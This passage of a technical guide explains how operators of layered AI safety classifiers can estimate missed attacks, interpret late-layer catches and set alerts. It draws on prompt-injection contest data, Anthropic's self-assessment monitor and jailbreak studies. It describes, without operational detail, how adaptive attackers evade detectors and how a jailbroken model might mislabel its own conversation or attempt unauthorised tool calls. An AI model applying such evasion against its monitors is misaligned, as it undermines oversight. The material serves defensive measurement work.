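A weekly figure for the gated layer might then be "about 55 real attacks (28 to 99), from four accounts, tests excluded". This is less impressive than a chart of 7,000 blocks, but it can change when attackers change their behavior.

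### Estimating the attacks that no layer caught

Labelling blocked requests doesn't measure how many attacks were missed. A low rate of attacks among allowed requests doesn't measure this either, as Axelsson pointed out, because when attacks are this rare, nearly every allowed request is harmless even if the detector catches nothing. In the invented example, 99.9999% of the requests the first layer allows are harmless, and the other ten are attacks.

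Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of a later catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of attacks, with two detectors in place of the two catches.

Suppose detectors A and B examine the same traffic. Reviewers confirm 800 attacks from A's flags and 500 from B's, with 400 attacks on both lists. A caught 400 of B's 500, or 80%. If A also catches 80% of all attacks, its 800 catches imply a total of 1,000:

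$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{800 \times 500}{400} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of attacks that A and B caught, and $m$ is the number that both caught. Together they caught 800 + 500 − 400 = 900 different attacks, so about 100 got past both. The standard error is about 16, which puts the number of missed attacks between roughly 70 and 130 if the method's assumptions hold.

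Reviewers have to confirm the attacks before anyone applies the formula. If each list also contained 100 harmless requests that the other did not, the formula would give 900 × 600 / 400 = 1,350, and the operator would search for hundreds of attacks that never happened.

An ordinary cascade log can't provide these numbers. In a gated cascade the two lists never overlap, so $m = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. In a routed cascade everything B catches is also on A's list, so $m = n_B$ and the estimate always equals $n_A$, which would mean A missed nothing, even when it did miss attacks.

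Shadow evaluation solves this for the gated design, because B then classifies the requests A blocked as well as those it allowed. The routed design is harder because B has to run on requests that A did not flag. In the invented service, a random 1% sample of those would contain one missed attack every ten days, and B would wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless requests from the sample in the same period. Sampling mainly from requests that scored just under A's threshold would find more attacks, but the operator would have to weight the results and would still learn little about attacks that A scores as ordinary.

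The method also assumes that catching an attack with A makes B no more or less likely to catch it. If both layers tend to miss the same attacks, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. As an extreme example, suppose there were another 300 attacks in a language that neither detector can read. The three counts and the estimate of 1,000 would stay the same, but the true number of missed attacks would be 400 instead of 100.

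The estimate is also too low when some attacks are easier to spot than others. Suppose that half of 1,000 attacks are plain requests, which each detector catches 90% of the time, and half are in code words, which each catches 30% of the time. Each detector then catches 600 attacks, and 450 of these are caught by both, so the estimate is 800 attacks in total. Together the detectors have caught 750, so the operator would conclude that they had missed 50, when they had missed 250. Separate estimates for the plain and coded attacks would correctly give 500 each, but the operator has to know that the two kinds exist.

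Uneven recall of this sort occurs in practice. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that OpenAI's new image classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. They note that the gap is known only because OpenAI published results by group, and that no other developer of such classifiers does so. A capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum, because it can show that attacks are getting past both detectors but can't rule that out.

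No statistical method can recover traffic that never reached a detector. The contractor platforms described by The Next Web ran for eleven months with a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both the blocking classifiers and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. A chart of blocks for those platforms would have stayed at zero throughout, and Anthropic learned what the exchanges contained only by going back to the raw transcripts. It said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps exist.

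Some customers also have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, so it cannot review them later. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, now in public beta, that looks for misuse spread over many requests from these customers while the data stays in their own cloud storage.

### Self-assessment at Anthropic

Another way to find out what existing detectors miss is to add one that works differently. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude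 refused, and gives a one-sentence reason for the assessment.

The assessment takes little computing power because the model's intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, it adds less than 2% to the cost of running the model, while a separate safety model that rereads everything can account for nearly a quarter of the total. The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

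On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier (a language model with detailed instructions) had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, not recall over all harmful conversations. For example, if there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flagged 800, self-assessment would flag 624 of those 800. If it also missed the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, its recall would be 62%. The comparison can also understate self-assessment's performance, because a conversation counted as a false positive may be real misuse that only self-assessment flagged.

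Shared blind spots are a realistic worry. Anthropic trained the assessments on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the Chinese report lists inherited blind spots among the method's limits. O’Shei (2026) also objects, in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that the model judging the conversation is the same one the attacker has just been trying to manipulate. A jailbreak that got Claude to cooperate might also get it to label the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier captures less of the context but hasn't been manipulated in the same way. For capture-recapture, self-assessment is therefore a poor choice to pair with the model's own refusals, and probably a better one to pair with an input classifier.

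There is some evidence that the model recognises misuse it wasn't trained on. According to the Chinese report, it still caught at least 80% of fraud cases after the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data. Model size mattered far more. Across four models at the same false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. An operator that changed models could therefore see its count of detected misuse multiply even if users behaved the same way.

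The strongest evidence for self-assessment is that, according to Zhang and colleagues, it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September 2026 it led the company to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate romance and investment scams. The child-abuse case alone could outnumber a month of other incidents if counted by request, but it is a single case if counted by customer. Either way, a record of blocks that left it out would have badly understated the amount of misuse.

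A false-positive rate of 1% is still very high by Axelsson's standards. On 10 million conversations a day, it would produce about 100,000 false flags, far too many for people to read. To handle this, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-risk flags in a day. In the invented service with a million ordinary accounts, the same false-positive rate and a rule requiring three flags in a day would pick out a little over 100 harmless accounts daily, few enough for a team to review.

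Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block anything. When tested as a live filter, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see at once which wording had triggered a block and keep changing it until something worked.

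## What a growing share of late catches shows about attackers

The fifth premise is that a shift towards late layers reflects a change in what attackers are doing, rather than in ordinary traffic or the system's settings. Computer-security teams have long drawn conclusions about intruders from the stage at which they caught them. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a Lockheed Martin paper, divides an intrusion into seven phases, called a *kill chain*. The intruder researches the target, builds a weapon such as a booby-trapped document, delivers it, runs code through a software flaw, installs a backdoor, opens a channel for remote control, and finally carries out the goal of the attack, usually stealing data.

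### What the stage of a catch reveals

Each phase depends on the one before, so if defenders find an intruder at the fifth phase, they can assume the first four succeeded. Analysts then work backwards to find out how, so that they can block the same delivery method next time. They also work forwards from early catches, such as a malicious email stopped by a filter. They take the attachment apart to see what it would have done, because the same backdoor may later arrive by a route the filter doesn't cover.

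The phase in which defenders catch an attack is only a rough guide to how much the attacker has changed. On 3 March 2009 Lockheed Martin's response team found an email whose PDF attachment used a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. A very similar email came the next day. On 23 March the same attacker sent a PowerPoint file that used a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. But the file carried the same backdoor, and the attacker connected from the same internet address used for the second email. The team stopped this attack on delivery, as it had the second, so a chart of catches by phase would not have shown the switch to an unknown flaw.

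Hutchins and colleagues also sketch a longer campaign in which the catch moves to a later phase when the attacker adapts. Defenders block a delivery in December. In March the attacker gets past that block by changing the delivery method, so a defence at a later phase has to stop the attack. By June the defenders have added protection at the earlier phases again, so catches can move back to those phases.

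SANS, a security-training organisation, has seen some groups keep the same delivery and control servers for years, while others vary their delivery but keep the same targets and tools. A shift towards late catches may therefore come from attackers changing one part of a familiar attack.

This reasoning applies to a gated cascade but not to a routed one, where attacks that beat the first layer never reach a later layer. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a first version of its defence that gave extra protection only to prompts a classifier considered risky. The classifier classified 116 of 300 harmful test requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

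A late catch can also come after much of the damage. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe an intrusion they investigated for Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker directed AI agents through a company's network in under ten hours, using more than 50 known techniques. According to Unit 42, the agents collected passwords from code repositories, used them to obtain master credentials, and extracted keys to the company's cloud services. They then tried to plant a backdoor in the files that define the company's cloud infrastructure, but branch protection, which limits how people can change shared code, stopped them.

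Under the kill chain model, that block was evidence that the attacker already had extensive access. It also didn't end the attack, because the attacker used the stolen keys to run AI models on the company's account. Adlam points out in *AI-Assisted Intrusion* that rejecting a code change doesn't disable keys already stolen. The closeness score from the nuclear comparison would be misleading here because it assumes that a block ends the attempt.

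### Two rounds of attacks on the same detectors

A single late catch shows how far one attacker got. The best evidence on whether attackers who adapt also raise the *share* of late catches comes from LLMail-Inject, the email contest that Microsoft helped organise. Its second phase added a blocklist that rejected first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases, using only those that had made the model call its email tool (25,323 from phase 1 and 3,688 from phase 2).

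| Detector | Recall on phase 1 attacks | Recall on phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker probe on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The detectors were the same for both sets of attacks, so the differences between the two columns must come from the attacks.

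The contest didn't record what a gated cascade of these detectors would have blocked at each layer, but the published figures are enough to estimate each layer's share. If the original text classifier runs first and the judge checks whatever it lets through, the two together catch 99.6% of attacks in phase 1. The classifier accounts for 60.4 points of that and the judge for the other 39.2, so the judge's share of all catches is about 39%. The combined figure for phase 2 isn't published, but it must lie between 96.5%, the judge's own recall, and 100%, which puts the judge's share between 56.0% and 57.5%.

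New attacks would therefore raise the late-layer share by at least 16 points even if thresholds and ordinary traffic stayed the same. This is good evidence that the effect in premise 5 can happen. It doesn't show that the system became less safe, because the fraction of attacks that got past both detectors was 0.4% in phase 1 and could have been anywhere from 0% to 3.5% in phase 2.

The result also depends on which detector runs first, even with the same contestants and emails. If the TaskTracker probe runs before the judge, the judge's share falls from about 24% in phase 1 to between 7% and 10% in phase 2, because the probe was better at catching the new attacks. A late layer's share rises as attackers adapt only if the new attacks are harder for the early layers in particular to catch.

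An operator would probably have changed the classifier between the two phases, as the organisers did. The same method gives the judge's share for each combination:

| | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier in front | 39% | 56–57.5% |
| Updated classifier in front | 32% | 50–51% |

The operator would see the share rise from 39% to about 50%. The new attacks raised it by about 17 points, and the better classifier lowered it by six or seven. Someone who looked only at the live figures would underestimate how much the attacks had changed. Separating the two effects requires saving the old attacks and keeping the old classifier working.

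Abdelnabi and colleagues advise caution in comparing the phases. The second phase added 110 new teams, so some of the difference may come from new contestants rather than from the original ones learning. It also used only two of the four retrieval set-ups and gave its models stricter instructions, which affects which attacks called the tool and so entered the comparison. Even so, they conclude from the replay that the attacks themselves probably became harder.

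The blocklist also makes the contest unlike ordinary traffic, where attackers can keep sending old jailbreaks for years and those attempts are counted in the same total as new ones.

### Four ways to reach the same share

Suppose a gated system with three layers receives 100,000 routine attack attempts a week, mostly copies of old jailbreaks, and 500 attempts from adaptive attackers. The layers catch 95%, 90% and 80% of the routine attempts that reach them, but only 10%, 30% and 50% of the adaptive ones. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out harmless requests for now.

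Of the routine attempts, 5,000 get past the first layer, 500 get past the second, and 100 get past the third. Of the adaptive attempts, 450 get past the first layer, 315 get past the second, and about 158 succeed. The last layer makes about 558 of roughly 100,240 blocks, a late-layer share of 0.56%, and there are about 258 breaches. The table shows what happens when one thing changes:

| Change from the starting week | Blocks at last layer | Late-layer share | Breaches |
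|---|---|---|---|
| None | 558 | 0.56% | 258 |
| Routine attempts halve | 358 | 0.71% | 208 |
| Adaptive attempts double | 715 | 0.71% | 415 |
| Looser first layer catches 93% of routine attempts | 718 | 0.72% | 298 |
| Better last layer catches 95% of routine and 80% of adaptive attempts | 727 | 0.72% | 88 |
| Adaptive attackers beat the last layer 95% of the time | 416 | 0.42% | 399 |

Four different events raise the share of late catches to almost the same value, but the number of breaches falls in two of them and rises in the other two. Doubling the adaptive attempts and halving the routine ones produce exactly the same share, because it depends only on the ratio of routine to adaptive attempts. However, doubling the adaptive attempts leaves twice as many breaches as halving the routine ones.

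The last row is the most worrying for an early-warning metric. When adaptive attackers learn to beat the final layer, it blocks fewer attacks, so the share of late catches falls by a quarter while breaches rise by more than half.

A short formula shows why this happens. Let $E$ be the fraction of attempts that reach the last layer, and let $h$ be the fraction of those that it stops. The late-layer share is

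$$S = \frac{E\,h}{1 - E(1-h)}$$

and the fraction of attempts that succeed is $E(1-h)$. The share rises if more attempts reach the last layer, which is bad, but it also rises if the last layer stops more of them, which is good. Nobody can tell from $S$ alone which of the two changed.

The share of late catches can reach 100% with no breaches. In one of the agent set-ups that Han tested, the model complied with the attack every time and the agent software stopped every attempt. The share is useful here because it shows that the system depends entirely on one layer, but it would be the same after a week of heavy attacks as after a week with few attacks.

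### Persistence, drift and a new mix of attacks

Attackers can raise the late-layer share by changing their behaviour, even if none of them learns how to beat the system. In the invented example, adaptive attempts could double because the same people tried twice as often.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested how much learning helps an attacker by having one language model attack another, with up to ten attempts for each harmful request. The target was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a defence that added warnings around each prompt and then had the model review its own reply. Of 100 sampled requests, 11 succeeded with a single attempt using a prompt from a standard benchmark. An attacker that could read the replies and revise its prompts succeeded on 48, and one told only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 41.

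The seven-request difference could be due to chance, so most of the gain came from trying again. Ten independent tries with an 11% chance each would succeed about 69% of the time, so a rise from 11 to 41 could happen without any learning. The test covered only one small model, and 100 requests are too few to rule out a modest benefit from reading the replies.

An operator can check whether an attacker is learning by listing each account's attempts in chronological order. Later attempts should tend to get through more layers if the attacker is learning, while the blocking layer should vary without a trend if the attacker is only persistent. The operator has to compare attempts within each account, because people who make ten attempts may have been more skilled from the start than those who give up after one.

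Attackers can also learn where the operator can't see them. *Trident* (2026), which describes a research system for detecting malware, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, then change the code until no scanner detects it. An attacker who practised this way on a public safety classifier could arrive with a finished attack. The operator's log might then contain a late block, or none, with no earlier failures.

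Attack methods also change across the internet. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted and voted on them, and the researchers sampled popular ones more often. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to avoid it.

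If a second layer had caught everything the detector missed, its share of catches would have risen about 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though nobody was targeting the system. This still fits the wording of premise 5, because what attackers do has changed, but it calls for a different response than targeted attacks would. Investigating accounts would achieve little, while retraining the detector could solve much of the problem. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, the miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

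*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of network attacks, describes drift in attack detection as permanent and only partly caused by attackers, since ordinary traffic drifts as well as the attacks.

A new mix of attacks can move catches between layers even if every individual attacker keeps to the same method. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how many of 100 harmful requests each safeguard blocked when the requests came in three forms. Their thresholds stayed fixed, and the guard model stood behind two text filters and two probes. From the block rates on Vicuna, it is possible to work out the guard model's share of the catches made by these five detectors:

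| Form of the request | What the earlier safeguards block | Guard model's share of catches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | At least 89 of 100 | At most 11% |
| With a fixed string of odd characters added | All 100 | 0% |
| Inside fluent text written to get past safeguards | None | 100% |

If fewer attackers used the odd strings and more used fluent text, the guard model's share would rise steeply. That would matter to the operator because almost everything would then depend on one layer. But the rise would not mean that a particular attacker had been studying the system.

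Security companies have the same difficulty with averages. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before discovery in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It also describes a widening gap between criminal groups that act quickly and espionage groups that try to stay hidden. The median over all cases can rise because patient intruders make up a larger share of them, even if no group becomes more patient. How victims discover an attack also depends on its type. According to Mandiant, the attackers informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases.

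### Rival explanations and how to check them

Before blaming attackers for a rise in late catches, an operator needs to rule out causes inside the system and among its ordinary users. Each leaves something that the operator can check:

| Possible cause of the rise | Check |
|---|---|
| Someone loosened an early threshold | Apply the old threshold to the logged scores and count again |
| The main model changed | Run a saved set of attacks against the old and new versions |
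| New users send unusual but harmless requests | Label a sample of late blocks, and recount using only older accounts |
| The last layer became better at catching attacks | Run its old and new versions on the same requests |
| Routine attacks became less common | Compare the number of blocks at each layer, not only the share |

**Threshold changes** are usually the easiest to check if the log contains scores and settings as well as verdicts. Suppose the first layer's threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.85. Any late block with a first-layer score between those values would have been an early block under the old setting, so an analyst can reclassify it as early. The correction is harder after an operator lowers the threshold, because the first layer then blocks requests that later layers used to receive. Restoring the comparison in that case requires shadow evaluation.

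An operator who changes models could see late catches jump or disappear within a day, before attackers have had time to react. This is because the model's own refusal is one of the layers, and some of the other layers read its activations. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, changing the model altered the probes' block rates but not those of the text filters or the guard model. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model, replayed them once on a Llama model with the same defence, and found that only 7% worked.

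A company that uses another firm's hosted model may not know that something has changed. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make GPT-4.1-mini carry out unauthorised tool calls. Within 50 queries it found a prompt that beat the model's strongest single prompt-based defence every time. In later measurement periods the attack no longer worked, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the cause was a change to the model, requests going to different servers, or the test conditions. The model still attempted a deletion in 41.4% of trials on a more varied set of prompts, so it hadn't become generally resistant. Running a small set of saved attacks every day would at least show when such a change happened.

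New users can raise the share by causing false alarms. In the invented example, if the last layer wrongly blocked 200 harmless requests from new users, the share would rise from 0.56% to 0.75% with no change in attacks or breaches. Labelling a sample of late blocks would reveal this. Counting only older accounts is quicker, but it also leaves out attackers who have just opened an account, so it works better as a check on the main figure than as a replacement for it.

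**A better late detector** is the most awkward explanation for the rise because it makes the rise good news. The operator can run the old and new versions on everything that reaches the last layer and count the attacks that only the new one catches. Those attacks would previously have succeeded without being counted. The operator should also label the additional blocks as real attacks or false alarms, since a detector can catch more just by flagging more of everything.

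These checks all keep one side fixed while the other changes. Running old attacks on the new system shows the effect of the system's changes, and running new attacks on the old system shows the effect of the attackers' changes. Abdelnabi and colleagues could run new attacks on the old system because they had kept every submission and most of the detectors. In the live contest they had changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the probes and the models' instructions all at once, and they say they can't determine how much each contributed to the lower success rate.

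### Using rates for each layer

A better summary than the late-layer share is, for each layer, the number of attacks that reached it and the fraction of them that it stopped. These are the figures for the weeks in the invented example:

| Change from the starting week | Stopped by first layer | Reached second layer: stopped | Reached last layer: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 5,450: 85.0% | 815: 68.4% |
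| Routine attempts halve | 94.2% | 2,950: 80.8% | 565: 63.3% |
| Adaptive attempts double | 94.2% | 5,900: 80.8% | 1,130: 63.3% |
| Looser first layer | 92.6% | 7,450: 86.4% | 1,015: 70.7% |
| Better last layer | 94.6% | 5,450: 85.0% | 815: 89.2% |
| Adaptive attackers beat the last layer | 94.6% | 5,450: 85.0% | 815: 51.0% |

The four events that produced almost the same late-layer share now look different. A change in the last layer's performance appears only in the final column, which shows whether it improved or worsened. Halving the routine attempts still produces the same percentages as doubling the adaptive ones, because both change the mix in the same way, but the counts differ. The number of attacks reaching the last layer falls from 815 to 565 in the first case, which means the system is under less pressure, and rises to 1,130 in the second, which means it is under more.

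The contest data give another reason to prefer these figures. With the original text classifier in front of the judge, the fraction of attacks reaching the judge rises from 39.6% in phase 1 to 57.5% in phase 2. Both numbers are exact because they depend only on the classifier's recall. The judge's share of catches also depends on how much its catches overlap with the classifier's, which wasn't published.

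A log of blocks isn't enough to calculate these rates, because it omits the attacks that got through. This omission also distorts the earlier layers' figures. In the starting week, the log shows 4,635 blocks at the second layer and 558 at the third, so the second layer appears to stop 89% of what reaches it, when the true figure is 85%. When adaptive attackers learn to beat the last layer, the second layer's apparent rate rises to 92%, although its performance hasn't changed.

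The operator therefore needs an independent measure of what the last layer misses. One option is to send the layer a set of known attacks every week and record how many it stops. An old test set would probably miss the change in the table's last row, because the layer still catches 80% of routine attacks and does worse only on the new ones. Adding recent late catches keeps the set closer to current methods. The set will still underrepresent the attacks that matter most, because an attack that got past the last layer can be added only after someone discovers it another way, such as by reviewing allowed requests or investigating an account.

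It also helps to separate copies of known attacks from other attempts before calculating any rate. In the example, the last layer makes 46% of all blocks of adaptive attempts, and that share doesn't change if routine attempts halve or adaptive attempts double. It drops to 8% when adaptive attackers learn to beat the last layer, a much clearer change than the fall from 0.56% to 0.42% in the overall share. Grouping near-identical prompts would remove much of the routine traffic, but a slightly altered version of an old jailbreak could end up in either group, so the split will be less clean in practice.

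## How to build an alert on late catches and investigate one

Counts for each layer are only useful if someone looks at them in time. An alert is a rule, written in advance, that defines which events or numbers a person should act on and how quickly.

### Single events and rates

A *late catch* here means an attempt that the last layer blocked and a reviewer confirmed was a real attack. In a gated cascade, that layer was the only defence left. If the attack was aimed at severe harm, such as building a biological weapon, one late catch is enough to justify an investigation, because waiting for a second would mean relying on the last layer to work again.

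Early blocks are too numerous to investigate individually, and most provide very little information. In the invented service with 10 million daily requests, the first layer blocked about 10,000 requests a day, and only 90 of those were attacks. An operator can chart these blocks and check the trend every week or so.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Late catch of an attempt at severe harm | Call someone at once and investigate it individually |
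| Late catch of a lesser attempt | Add it to the weekly count, which has its own alarm |
| Block by an early layer | Follow the trend |
| A busy early layer stops blocking anything | Call someone at once |

The last row is there because early counts are useful for detecting outages. If a layer normally makes 30 blocks an hour, an hour with none almost certainly means the layer or its logging has stopped working.

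Confirmation takes time, but people should learn of a severe attempt right away. An automated reviewer can read each last-layer block first and alert a person if the block looks both real and severe. OpenAI grades alerts in a similar way when it monitors its own coding agents. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read, though this figure doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

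### Four late catches a week

Suppose that an operator normally sees four late catches a week and wants an alarm for when attackers start getting further. If the catches are independent of each other, the weekly count $X$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. With an average of $\lambda$, the chance that the count reaches an alarm level $c$ is

$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{x=0}^{c-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}$$

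Setting $\lambda = 4$ gives the chance of a false alarm in a normal week, and $\lambda = 8$ gives the chance of noticing that the rate has doubled:

| Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of noticing a doubled rate in any week | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in a week | Once in 21 years | 11% | 8.9 weeks |
| 9 in a week | Once in 47 weeks | 41% | 2.5 weeks |

An alarm set at 12 late catches a week, three times the normal number, would usually miss a doubling for two months. The delay matters because attacks are also getting through. If the last layer stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, a doubling from four late catches a week to eight means that successful attacks rise from one a week to two. Setting the alarm at 12 instead of 9 would add more than six weeks to the average wait, and so about 13 more successful attacks before anyone noticed. The lower threshold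 is probably better, even though it would cause one false alarm a year.

The table depends on knowing the normal rate. If the true average were five a week, a threshold of 9 would give a false alarm about once every 15 weeks. Ten weeks of records aren't enough to reliably distinguish an average of four from one of five.

Whether the catches are independent matters even more. Suppose the average of four catches a week comes from an average of two attackers, each caught twice. The weekly count then varies more, and the alarm at 12 sounds falsely about once in 60 weeks instead of once in 21 years. Counting campaigns instead of requests prevents most of these extra false alarms.

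Splitting the count also creates more chances for a false alarm. If an operator keeps separate charts for 20 kinds of harm, and each chart averages four catches a week and has an alarm at 9, the operator should expect a false alarm every two or three weeks.

### Adding up small excesses

A weekly alarm counts only that week's catches. When the average is four a week, a week with eight or more happens by chance about 5% of the time, so one such week is weak evidence of a change. A three-week total of 24 or more happens by chance less than 0.2% of the time, but three weeks of eight catches each would trigger neither weekly alarm.

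A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) keeps a running total of the excess. Each week, the operator takes the new count $x_t$, subtracts a reference value $k$, and adds the result to last week's total. If the answer is negative, the total goes back to zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level the operator wants to detect. To detect a doubling from four to eight, that value is six. The exact best value for Poisson counts is about 5.8, but six is easier to work with. The total tends to fall by two in a normal week, so it keeps returning to zero. After a doubling, it tends to rise by two a week.

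Here is an invented run of five weeks, with the alarm set at a total of 8:

| Week | Late catches | Minus 6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 8: alarm |

No single week came close to 12. To compare such charts, engineers use the *average run length*, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before an alarm sounds. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. For Poisson counts, it comes out as follows:

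| Alarm when the running total reaches | False alarms | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Once in 33 years | 4.6 weeks |
| 5 | Once in 3.3 years | 3.1 weeks |

The chart with an alarm at 8 is faster than the weekly alarm at 12 and has fewer false alarms. The chart with an alarm at 5 is slightly slower than the weekly alarm at 9 but has less than a third as many false alarms.

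CUSUM is worse at detecting a sudden burst. A week with 13 catches adds only 7 to the total, which might not trigger an alarm set at 8, so it makes sense to keep a weekly alarm as well. The operator should also be careful about updating the normal rate, because if a program recalculates it every month from recent weeks, a slow rise in attacks becomes the new normal and the alarm never sounds.

### Alarms for hours and days

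A weekly count is too slow for an automated attacker who can make thousands of attempts in an hour. Engineers who run large websites combine fast and slow alarms, and Google's *Alerting on SLOs* develops this method in six steps.

Google's example is a service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its *error budget*. The *burn rate* is how fast the service uses up this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10, it lasts three.

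1. **Alert if the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%.** This catches every serious problem but could sound 144 times a day while the service still keeps its promise.
2. **Use a 36-hour window.** The alert now requires 5% of the month's budget, so it has fewer trivial causes. But it can keep sounding for 36 hours after a brief outage.
3. **Go back to a short window, but require the high rate to last.** Google advises against this, because the timer restarts whenever the service briefly recovers. Repeated short outages might never trigger the alert.
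4. **Alert on the burn rate.** An hour at a burn rate of 36 uses 5% of the budget and calls someone. A steady burn rate of 35 never does, although it would use the whole budget in 20.5 hours.
5. **Use several burn rates at once.** Google suggests calling someone if the service uses 2% of the budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, the system opens a ticket for the next working day.
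6. **Add a second, shorter window to each rule.** The alert sounds only if the problem is still going on, and stops soon after it ends.

The same arithmetic works for attacks. Suppose that an operator allows for 720 attacks a month reaching the last layer, or one an hour, perhaps because its risk assessment assumed that demand. Three of Google's rules then become:

| Attacks over the long window | And over the short window | Response |
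|---|---|---|
| More than 14 in one hour | More than 1 in five minutes | Call someone |
| More than 36 in six hours | More than 3 in 30 minutes | Call someone |
| More than 72 in three days | More than 6 in six hours | Open a ticket |

The allowance has to be well above the normal rate. If one attack an hour were normal, the three-day total would exceed its limit nearly half the time. The counts would also need automatic labels, since people can't confirm attacks within five minutes.

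Burn rates don't suit rare events. With an allowance of eight late catches a week, a single catch uses 2.9% of the monthly budget, so every catch would trigger the one-hour rule. Google describes the same problem for a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure means a burn rate of 1,000. Google suggests combining small services that can fail together, or adding artificial traffic. An AI operator could combine related products, or use burn rates on the busier middle layers and CUSUM on the last one. Artificial attacks are a good way to test the alarm, as long as the operator leaves them out of the real count.

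### The people who answer the alarms

A well-chosen alert threshold doesn't help if the people on duty have learned to ignore the alerts. Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders, have a lot of experience with this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, cites measurements from one large centre where about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01%) was linked to a real attack.

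Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, and then interviewed 21. The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected the activity but someone in the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. A security researcher's blocked requests are benign triggers. Retraining the classifier may not help much with them, because the reviewer lacks information about the account.

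The evidence that false alarms do serious damage is not clear-cut. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers at security operations centres and concluded that false positives did not greatly affect the centres' work. Managers and analysts also disagreed about what the problems were. The study is small and reports what people think, so it can't show how many attacks tired analysts miss.

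*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested this more directly by giving real alarms to 12 staff at a working security operations centre. They made the right decision 83% of the time but seldom gave a correct reason for it. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation can lead a later investigator to the wrong layer, so a reviewer who confirms a late catch should write down the evidence as well as the verdict.

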